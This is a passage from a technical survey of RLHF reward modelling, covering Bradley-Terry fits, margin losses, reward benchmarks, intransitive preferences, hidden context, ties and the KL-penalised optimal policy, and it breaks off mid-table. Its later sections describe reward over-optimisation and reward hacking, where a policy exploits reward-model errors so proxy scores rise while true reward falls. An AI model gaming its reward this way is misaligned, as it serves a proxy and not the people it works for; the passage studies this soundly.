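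The classifiers did better overall and at every dataset size from 5,000 to 40,000 comparisons. This is a little surprising, because the simulated noise followed a sigmoid of the true reward difference, exactly as Bradley-Terry assumes. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but human labels are probably noisier than that, because an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that between 16% and 27% of labels go against the majority view. However, the experiments used small models trained on fixed features, with no human labels, so they don't establish that a classifier would beat Bradley-Terry when developers train the whole network on real comparisons.

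Sun and colleagues also tried comparing responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models substantially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality, apparently because responses to different prompts differed more in quality, which made the simulated labels more reliable.

### When the size of the gap matters

RLHF usually subtracts a KL penalty from the reward, so two reward models that rank responses identically can lead to different policies. If the reference policy produces two responses equally often and beta is 1, shifting their probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2 incurs a penalty of 0.193. If a reward model scores the first response 1 point higher than the second, the shift raises the average reward by 0.3, which is more than the penalty. If the gap is only 0.5 points, the average reward rises by 0.15, which is less than the penalty.

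Multiplying all scores by the same number is harmless if beta changes by the same factor, but no single beta can compensate for cubing them, because cubing stretches some gaps more than others. Bai and colleagues note that when scores are calibrated, a given rise in reward corresponds to a predictable rise in how often people prefer the policy's responses. They found that this relationship no longer holds when training pushes towards much higher scores, where the policy can exploit the reward model's errors.

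### Margin terms

The standard loss treats a slight preference and an overwhelming one alike. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences. Other developers put it into the loss as a margin, m:

loss = −ln sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With a margin m, the gradient of the loss with respect to the reward gap d has magnitude 1 − sigmoid(d − m). For a gap of 2, a margin of 1 raises this magnitude from 0.119 to 0.269, so training keeps widening a gap that the plain loss would change little.

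A margin worsens calibration because the reward gap no longer represents the log-odds of the choice. If 80% of labellers prefer A and every comparison has a margin of 1, the best-fitting gap is 2.15 instead of 1.39, which implies a preference rate of about 90% under the sigmoid. The order is still right.

Setting a different margin for each pair requires a measure of preference strength. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal et al., 2025) notes that developers usually take this from numerical ratings or another reward model. It proposes asking which of two preferences is stronger, and using the weaker pair's current score gap as the margin for the stronger pair. The paper tests this in DPO, using score differences in an existing dataset to decide which preference was stronger. The version that gave every preference equal representation was the most accurate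 on held-out pairs, about 8 percentage points above the nearest baseline. A version that sampled pairs of preferences at random, and so emphasised strong ones, produced better responses. Improving accuracy on weak preferences can apparently reduce accuracy on strong ones, which seem to matter more for what the model writes.

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin et al., 2025; unrelated to *CHARM*) computes the margin from the reward model itself, which can still generate text. The margin is larger when the model assigns a higher probability to the chosen response than to the rejected one. The resulting reward model for role-playing chatbots ranked preferences 13% better than a plain Bradley-Terry model. The method also added new training data, so the margin may account for only part of the gain.

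### Accuracy on current benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024) introduced a widely used test in which each prompt has one chosen and one rejected response, covering chat, reasoning and safety. Recent reward models do very well on it. For example, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports 93.7% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Labeller disagreement doesn't limit accuracy in the same way here, because many of the pairs have a checkable answer, such as working code against code with a bug. The same model scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and for bias towards style, and 73.4% on JudgeBench.

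*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models score about 20 points lower on its harder benchmark than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format. According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), most of RewardBench 2's 1,865 cases set one chosen response against three rejected ones, so random guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. If the comparisons were independent, a model that ranked the chosen response above any one rejected response 90% of the time would rank it above all three only 73% of the time.

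A more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores were associated with worse results after RLHF. Malik and colleagues report that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with downstream performance.

The problem also affects generative reward models, which are language models that write out a verdict instead of outputting a score. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) found that 20–30% of these models' correct verdicts came with flawed reasons, so some of their measured accuracy may come from guessing. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of judge for training creative-writing policies. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on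 a fixed set of stories, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. However, the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and a third model decided which policy was better. A limited follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive.

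## Where human comparisons depart from the Bradley-Terry model

A reward model outputs one score per response even when no set of scores could reproduce people's preferences. Training still converges in that case, and the loss alone doesn't reveal the problem, because a bad fit looks much like noisy labels. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that scores can fit the preferences exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of responses, which is the rule for chains of odds applied to a chain that ends where it started.

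### Cycles

Suppose people prefer response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. Each preference has log-odds of 0.85, so the total around the loop is 2.54, but the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be zero. Every response wins half its comparisons overall, so the fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair, as it would if people had no preference.

One possible cause is that people use different criteria for different pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test data this way from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses separately for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. A and B might be compared on honesty, and B and C on helpfulness. The resulting cycles are useful for testing preference models, but they don't show how often people switch criteria on their own.

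Cycles can also come from pooling the choices of people who are each consistent. If a third of people rank the responses A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that a single language model's choices can form cycles in the same way, because repeated samples draw on different orderings. A consistent ranking contains at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so pooling consistent rankings can't make the three rates add up to more than 200%. The rates in the 70% cycle add up to 210%, so consistent rankings alone could not have produced it.

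Intransitivity in human labels is hard to measure. A labeller who ranks nine responses can't produce a cycle, because a ranking is already an order, and many datasets don't have the same person compare all three pairs in a set of three responses. Xing analysed human votes from Chatbot Arena and found a cyclic share of 4.2%, where sampling noise alone would give 2.5% on average (p = 0.008). The effect is probably real but small. The analysis compares whole chatbots, so averaging over many prompts could hide larger cycles among the responses to one prompt.

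AI judges are easier to test. A judge that compared three responses by tossing a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found intransitive verdicts in 4.0–8.5% of cases for GPT-4-Turbo and 21–23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, the latter close to the coin-toss rate. For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) reports 10.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

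More capable models seem to be more consistent judges. Across 20 models, *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) found a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle. Some of the cycles come from position bias, a tendency to favour the first or the second response shown, but the correlation was still −0.60 without the most biased models.

### Preferences without scores

A general preference model predicts the preference rate for each pair directly, so it can represent cycles. The simplest kind takes both responses as input together. Comparing every pair among 100 responses therefore requires 4,950 evaluations, whereas a reward model would need to compute only 100 scores.

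*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a cheaper version that turns each response into a list of numbers and computes preferences from pairs of lists. With two numbers per response, (a₁, a₂) for A and (b₁, b₂) for B, the log-odds of A over B could be

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping the responses reverses the sign. If the second number is always 1, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, which is the Bradley-Terry model. If the three responses are points spaced 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 0.99, each beats the next 70% of the time.

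This leaves reinforcement learning without a single number to maximise. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response, and its payoff is its probability of winning the comparison minus its probability of losing. Nash learning looks for a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, usually among policies close to the reference policy. In the 70% cycle, this policy produces each response a third of the time. A policy that always produced A would lose 70% of the time to one that always produced C. Training is harder with this method because the best policy against an opponent changes as the opponent does.

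### Mixed populations

The Bradley-Terry model can fail to fit a group's choices even when nobody's preferences are cyclic. Suppose half of a group have score gaps of 3 between A and B and between B and C, while the other half are indifferent among all three. The first half choose A over B 95.3% of the time and the second half 50%, so A beats B 72.6% of the time overall. B beats C at the same rate. Under the model, the odds multiply, so A should beat C 87.6% of the time, but the true figure is 74.9%. It is only slightly above 72.6% because the first half were already nearly certain to choose A over B, and the second half still choose at random between A and C. A model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons predicts 67.0% for A over B and for B over C, which is too low, and 80.5% for A over C, which is too high.

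Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the labeller is or which criterion they used. They prove that, with unlimited data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, an old voting rule that here means a response's average probability of beating the others. This follows because, at the maximum of the likelihood, each response's expected number of wins equals its actual number. A higher score always means more expected wins, so the response with more actual wins gets the higher score.

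The Borda count can rank a response first even when a majority prefers another. Suppose 60% of people rank the responses A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone chooses accordingly. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average is 70% and it gets the highest score. If the developers had left C out of the dataset, A would have come first. B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, but few developers choose a voting rule deliberately.

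The Borda count also reflects little of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to 20% of students and −1 point to the other 80%. Its average value is 1.2 points, but it loses 80% of comparisons. If hidden context only adds the same kind of independent noise to every response's utility, the fitted order matches the order of average utilities, but in general no method can recover that order from comparisons alone.

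Siththaranjan and colleagues found evidence of the problem in Bai and colleagues' data, where some labels reflect helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained reward models on each kind of label separately and on both together, then tested how often each model preferred a harmful response to a jailbreak prompt, a prompt designed to get past a chatbot's safety training.

| Reward model | Labels | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
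|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models in the table output a probability for each of several possible scores instead of a single score. A wide spread suggests that people disagree about a response. In another version, which outputs a mean and a variance, the responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for helpfulness labels and 77% for harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the combined data. The lower figure shows that the model detected the conflict between the two kinds of labels, although it had no information about which labels were which.

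Ranking each response by a very low percentile of its scores reduced the preference for harmful responses, whereas detecting the conflict did not. This ranking rule lowered accuracy by two points compared with the standard model, and it would presumably also penalise good answers on subjects where people disagree.

A separate distribution for each response doesn't show whether the same people dislike several of them. In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) instead learn a set of complete reward functions, intended to include one for each group, without labels for group membership. Someone still has to decide which function to use for a given user. Pairwise data also limit how well such methods can separate groups. Raheja and Pochhi cite a proof that identifying different types of annotator requires rankings of at least three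 responses.

### How much average utility can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility can be lost by ignoring these differences. In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the person prefers A to B with probability sigmoid(k × (u(A) − u(B))). A larger k makes choices follow utilities more reliably. The paper writes k as β, which is unrelated to the coefficient on the KL penalty. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the policy it produces, for the population where this ratio is largest.

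If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k))

For k = 5 this is 2.53, regardless of how many people take part. The proof constructs a population whose choices don't reveal which response has the highest average utility. Suppose just under 20% of people have a utility of 1 for A and 0 for every other response, while the rest have 0 for A and 0.1 for each of the others. The minority choose A 99.3% of the time and the majority choose it 37.8% of the time, so A wins exactly half its comparisons, and all the other pairs are evenly split too. A's average utility is 0.199 and every other response's is 0.080, but because every pair is evenly split, a method could identify A only by luck.

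Nash learning achieves this bound with or without a limit on KL divergence. RLHF and DPO, which are equivalent in this analysis, do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about k for large k, and at most the square of this bound (6.4 for k = 5). With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially with k.

These are worst cases, and distortion may be much lower with real preferences. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. Nash learning had an average distortion of 1.28 for the worst-served group. Their method, which can give different groups different mixtures of responses, reduced this to 1.08. It requires knowing which groups each user belongs to, and it needs more data when groups are smaller.

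### Ties

People sometimes can't choose between two responses, but the Bradley-Terry model assigns no probability to ties. Xing reports that 31% of Chatbot Arena votes are ties. Developers often discard such pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Llama 3's developers dropped pairs with similar responses before DPO training.

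Two older models include ties. Rao and Kupper's, from 1967, assumes that judges notice a difference only if it exceeds a threshold, α. With d for A's score minus B's, the probabilities are:

- A wins: sigmoid(d − α)
- B wins: sigmoid(−d − α)
- tie: whatever remains

Davidson's 1970 model gives a tie its own strength, 2ν√(s(A)s(B)), and divides each outcome's strength by the total to get its probability. A larger ν makes ties more common. The table shows both models' predictions for a score difference of 2, with each model set so that equally good responses tie half the time.

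| Model | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 88.1% | – | 11.9% |
| Rao-Kupper | 71.1% | 24.6% | 4.3% |
| Davidson | 53.4% | 39.3% | 7.2% |

Davidson's model keeps the odds of A winning rather than losing at exp(2), or about 7.4 to 1, as in Bradley-Terry. Rao and Kupper's model raises them to about 16 to 1.

Chen, Yang and colleagues use the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models in DPO, where d is the difference in implicit rewards. For pairs with a winner, the Rao-Kupper loss is the same as the margin loss used in reward modelling, with α as the margin. For ties, both losses push d towards zero.

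Experiments on translation and summarisation tested the DPO losses that allow for ties. For translation, an automatic metric scored 32 translations of each sentence. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tie. Adding ties to ordinary DPO, which still labelled one response in each tie the winner, made results worse at almost every distance from the reference policy. The new losses avoided this drop. Ties also kept the trained policy closer to the reference policy, even with the ordinary loss. The practical benefit seems modest, since discarding ties also avoids the drop. The experiments also didn't include any ties declared by people.

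A tie, like a small score difference, doesn't always mean that two responses are equally good. Xing points out that the important difference may be hard to notice. A labeller who misses a subtle falsehood may call a tie, and a tie-aware loss would then train the policy as if the falsehood didn't matter. Some labels may not reflect a settled opinion. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

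### Which pairs people compare

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the expected Bradley-Terry loss is, up to a constant, the KL divergence between the actual and predicted preference rates, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often people compare them. These proportions make no difference if the model is right and there is enough data, because it can then match every rate. If the model is wrong, the fit favors accuracy on common pairs over accuracy on rare ones.

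In an example from Xing, response A is best, B is second and C is third. People prefer A to B and A to C 59.9% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88.1% of the time because the difference between B and C is much easier to notice. The majority is right about every pair. But when each pair is compared equally often, B's fitted score is 0.12 higher than A's. Doubling the number of comparisons between A and B, with the same preferences, puts A ahead by 0.09.

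Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that sampling can have much larger effects. For some sets of preferences where the majority choice between any two responses follows a single ranking, changing how often each response appears can put the top-ranked response in any position except last. They mainly analyze IPO, a method related to DPO.

Sampling also changes during training if developers keep collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses. In the 70% cycle, when the policy mostly produces A, the comparisons favor C, because C beats A. Once the policy mostly produces C, they favor B, and once it mostly produces B, they favor A again. Chen, He and colleagues prove that training can oscillate indefinitely under cyclic preferences when updates are aggressive and most samples come from the current policy.

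The exponential distortion that Gölz and colleagues found for RLHF also depends on sampling. In their example, almost all comparisons involve C, but the reference policy hardly ever produces C and the KL limit prevents the trained policy from producing it often. The trained policy therefore chooses mainly between A and B, which people have rarely compared directly. A tiny minority who strongly prefer B can give it a higher score than A, even though A's average utility is far higher. It is an open question whether losses this large can occur when the compared responses come from the reference policy itself.

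Developers can also choose pairs so that the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it holds if, for each prompt, the chosen response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. Olmo 3's pairs, which take the chosen response from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model, roughly meet this condition. The score is then the log of the ratio between the strong model's probability for a response and the weak model's. It measures how much more typical the response is of the strong model than of the weak one, which may differ from how good the response is.

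### The case for keeping the model

A false model can still predict well. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested the Bradley-Terry model on eight datasets, including chess, tennis and Chatbot Arena, and rejected it on all of them. But on seven of the eight, the best rating system with one skill score per player predicted the next result better than the more flexible alternatives tested, which used several numbers per player or a separate win rate for every pair, though the margin on Chatbot Arena was tiny. The exception was the card game Hearthstone, which had only 27 competitors and about 4,600 games for each.

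The likely reason is that simple models need less data. For Chatbot Arena's 129 chatbots, the Bradley-Terry model has to estimate only 128 independent score differences, while a model with a separate win rate for each pair has to estimate 8,256. Estimating all those rates adds more error than Bradley-Terry's false assumptions do. Language-model preference data are even sparser, but the argument is weaker for neural preference models because they can generalize across responses, as reward models do.

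Bradley-Terry scores can reduce the harm from intransitive labels. Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots using an AI judge whose preferences were sometimes intransitive. Ranking each chatbot by its win rate against one fixed opponent made the ranking depend on which opponent they chose. Comparing every pair and fitting Bradley-Terry scores raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) similarly uses Bradley-Terry for reward models as a smooth approximation to partly intransitive preferences, after finding and localising inconsistent labels.

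A model can predict preferences well and still rank responses wrongly. Tang and colleagues warn that Elo can put players in the wrong order under uneven matchmaking, even when a true order exists. Chen, He and colleagues show that IPO avoids this error if, whenever A ranks above B and B above C, people prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. The same condition is enough for Bradley-Terry scores if both responses in each pair come independently from the same source, because the scores then put responses in the same order as their average win rates. The half-indifferent population meets this condition, so the fit gets the order right even though it predicts 80.5% for A over C instead of 74.9%. Xing's example fails it because people prefer A to C less often than they prefer B to C.

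## Maximising reward with a penalty for leaving the reference policy

The last stage of two-stage RLHF adjusts the policy so that its responses score well on the reward model without moving far from the reference policy. For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E is the average over responses y drawn from the policy π, r is the reward, π_ref is the reference policy and β is the weight on the penalty. Training maximises the average of J over many prompts. Because a policy has a separate distribution over responses for each prompt, we can find the best policy one prompt at a time.

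Suppose only two responses are possible and the reference policy produces them equally often. Let their rewards be 1 and 0, and beta be 1.

| Probability of the better response | Average reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (reference policy) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.193 | 0.607 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

Always producing the better response earns the most reward, but the penalty cancels most of it. The policy with the highest reward after subtracting the penalty produces that response 73.1% of the time, which is also how often people prefer it under the Bradley-Terry model.

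### Solving for the best policy

Rafailov and colleagues set out the general solution, which earlier work had already found. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, so both terms fit inside one average:

J(π) = E[r − β ln(π / π_ref)]

Taking out a factor of −β and writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) gives

J(π) = −β E[ln(π / (π_ref exp(r/β)))]

This is nearly a KL divergence, but the denominator is not a probability distribution, because its values for all the responses don't add up to 1. Their total is called the partition function:

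Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

Dividing by Z(x) produces a proper distribution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J(π) = β ln Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term is the same for every policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality, which follows from ln u ≤ u − 1). The objective is therefore highest when π equals π_opt, the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/beta). In the example, Z is 0.5 × 2.718 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.859, and its logarithm is 0.620, the best value in the table.

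The arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores does not affect π_opt, because adding a constant c to every reward for a prompt multiplies both the numerator and Z by exp(c/β).

The derivation allows the policy to be any distribution. A real network can only approximate π_opt, and training may stop well short of it. But the last formula still applies, so raising J always means reducing the KL divergence from π_opt. In *Lecture 10* of the RLHF course, Lambert notes that this direction of the divergence penalises a policy only for responses to which it assigns probability. A policy with limited capacity may therefore concentrate on some of the good responses and miss others.

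### Why nobody computes the partition function

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the vocabulary size of the Llama models as 32,000 tokens, which allows 32,000²⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰¹, responses of 200 tokens.

Since Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference policy's responses, one could try to estimate it from a sample. Suppose one response in 10,000 has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. For the rare response, exp(r/β) is exp(10), or about 22,000, so Z is about 3.2. A sample of 1,000 responses would miss the rare one about 90% of the time and give an estimate of 1. If the sample included it once, the estimate would be about 23.

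Reinforcement learning doesn't need Z, because β ln Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy. DPO doesn't need it either, because this term cancels when DPO compares two responses to the same prompt.

### The reference policy as a prior

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the results to add up to 1. The formula for π_opt has the same form. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. Suppose the reference policy favours B over A by 9 to 1, but A's reward is 2 points higher. With β = 1, the evidence favours A over B by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. The odds on A become 7.4 to 9, a probability of 45%. Halving β squares that factor to 54.6 and raises the probability to 86%.

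The optimal policy gives zero probability to any response that the reference policy never produces, however high its reward. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that it gives some probability to every other response. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

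The Bayesian reading separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. One method is reinforcement learning, and another is to sample from the reference policy and discard unsuitable responses. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), which simulates reinforcement learning for black-box agents, proves the same equivalence. But the reading doesn't determine how much a point of reward should count as evidence, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers little guidance on settings such as beta.

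### What beta does to a majority

For two responses A and B, the formula for π_opt gives

odds on A under the policy = odds on A under the reference × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

In the Bradley-Terry model, exp(r(A) − r(B)) is the odds that a person prefers A to B. The optimal policy's odds of producing A rather than B are therefore the reference policy's odds multiplied by the 1/β power of the human odds. The table shows how often the optimal policy produces A rather than B when the reference policy produces them equally often.

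| Beta | 51% prefer A | 60% prefer A | 80% prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.5% | 55.1% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 52.0% | 69.2% | 94.1% |
| 0.1 | 59.9% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |

A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5. With a beta of 0.1 these become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

If the reference policy instead produces B nine times as often as A, a 60% preference for A leads the optimal policy to produce A only 14% of the time with a beta of 1, but 86% of the time with a beta of 0.1. Reducing beta weakens the reference policy's influence and exaggerates the majority's preference.

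### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues regard any mismatch between the policy's odds and people's preference odds as a bias of the algorithm, because it would remain even with a perfect reward model. They call the extreme case preference collapse: the reference policy gives one of two responses almost no probability, and the trained policy then almost never produces it, whatever people prefer. Replacing the KL divergence with related measures of distance doesn't remove the problem.

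They sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference policy's relative probabilities were usually close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suggest that differences in length may be the cause, since a response's probability falls steeply as it gets longer. The measurement probably overstates how far opinions collapse, because it compares the probabilities of two exact strings. If people ask for a drink suggestion, the share of answers that recommend tea is a total over all the ways of recommending it, and this may be far less lopsided.

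Their remedy is to replace the KL penalty with a bonus equal to the policy's entropy, which is the average of −ln π over its responses:

J(π) = E[r(x, y) − ln π(y | x)]

By the same steps, the best policy is now exp(r) divided by its sum over all responses, which is Luce's rule. A 60/40 preference between two responses gives a policy that produces them in a 60/40 ratio, whatever the reference policy is. Xiao and colleagues prove that this regulariser is the only one with that property, apart from added terms that don't affect the optimum.

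Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus failed on real text. The trained OPT-1.3B model had a perplexity of about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model as uncertain.) With a beta of 1, the KL penalty is equivalent to the same entropy bonus plus the average of ln π_ref, and dropping that second term removes its pressure to write normal text. Even if a reward model scored every nonsense string 100 points below a sensible answer, the optimal policy would still make each string about 10⁻⁴³ times as likely as that answer. There are vastly more than 10⁴³ such strings, so together they would be far more likely than the answer.

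*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) also tested entropy bonuses without a reference policy. The bonuses led to severe over-optimisation in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, and the KL divergence kept growing in a smaller model and a larger one. Training with a KL penalty stayed stable at a higher learning rate.

Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy bonus only where the reference probability exceeds a threshold, and the usual penalty elsewhere. They measured the KL divergence between the policy's relative probabilities for pairs of responses and the reward model's preferences. On Llama-2-7B with a beta of 1, their method reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57, but it also lengthened the average response from 108 to 254 tokens and raised perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6.

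### When is sharpening a fault?

Suppose 60% of labellers pick the correct answer to a sum and 40% pick a wrong one. A policy that matched these proportions would be wrong 40% of the time, so sharpening is clearly better here. Xiao and colleagues accept this and call for matching only on prompts with no single correct answer.

Even for matters of taste, matching may not give individual users what they want. If 60% of users would like coffee and 40% tea, a policy that suggests them in those proportions satisfies 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, of users. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 60%. Asking users which they want, or offering both, would do better than either policy.

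Matching makes more sense when someone uses many responses together. A restaurant chain that uses a model to simulate customers needs to know whether demand for a vegan dish is 10% or 40%, and a writer who asks for twenty plots wants them to differ. Korbak and colleagues add that a policy with a full distribution can express uncertainty, which is useful even in translation, where a reader may want only the best version.

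A 60/40 split produces a reward gap of 0.41 whether it reflects mistakes or differences in taste, so no single beta can sharpen splits caused by mistakes while preserving those caused by taste.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward causes mode collapse, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy tends to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. This method would need adjusting for Bradley-Terry scores because they have no natural zero and can be negative.

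### Over-optimisation

Apart from preserving variety, the penalty is supposed to keep the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a policy moves away. Because human labels would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on these labels. They optimised against the proxies, by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, and tracked the large model's score, which served as the true reward.

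The proxy's score kept rising, while the true reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the curves for the gain in true reward were:

- best-of-n: d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: d(a − b ln d)

The constants differed between the two methods and changed smoothly with the proxy's size. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. By these formulas, best-of-n loses its whole gain at 4 times the KL divergence at which that gain peaks, and reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach a given reward, so the same KL divergence can mean very different amounts of optimisation.

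The square root also follows from the formula for π_opt in a simple case. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, reweighting the responses by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β and produces a KL divergence K of σ²/(2β²). The gain in average reward is therefore σ√(2K).

Random errors in the proxy can't fully explain the later fall in true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise with the same variance as the true reward, half of any rise in the proxy score is a rise in true reward, so the true reward never falls. For it to fall, the errors must get worse or change in kind as the policy moves towards extreme scores.

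Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the policy's proxy score at a given KL divergence, but not its true reward. In effect, the penalty worked like stopping training early, and the researchers set it to zero in all their other reinforcement-learning experiments. They warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from a recent policy, so even the runs without the penalty were somewhat constrained. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) likewise concluded that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

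### What later experiments found

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how far a policy can safely move for a given amount of data. They model the problem as using comparisons to pick the best of many normally distributed rewards. With M comparisons, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL budget, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow with log M, so a hundred times as many comparisons would support only about 4.6 more units of KL divergence.

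The experiments testing this used a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of true rewards and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while M itself explained 57%. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and reweighted samples rather than training a policy.

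*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) compared training with and without the KL penalty on a general instruction-following dataset. It also tested gradient regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. This favours policies whose reward doesn't change sharply when their parameters change slightly. The table gives the win rate of each policy's responses against reference answers, as judged by an AI.

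| Method | 0.5B parameters | 1.5B parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
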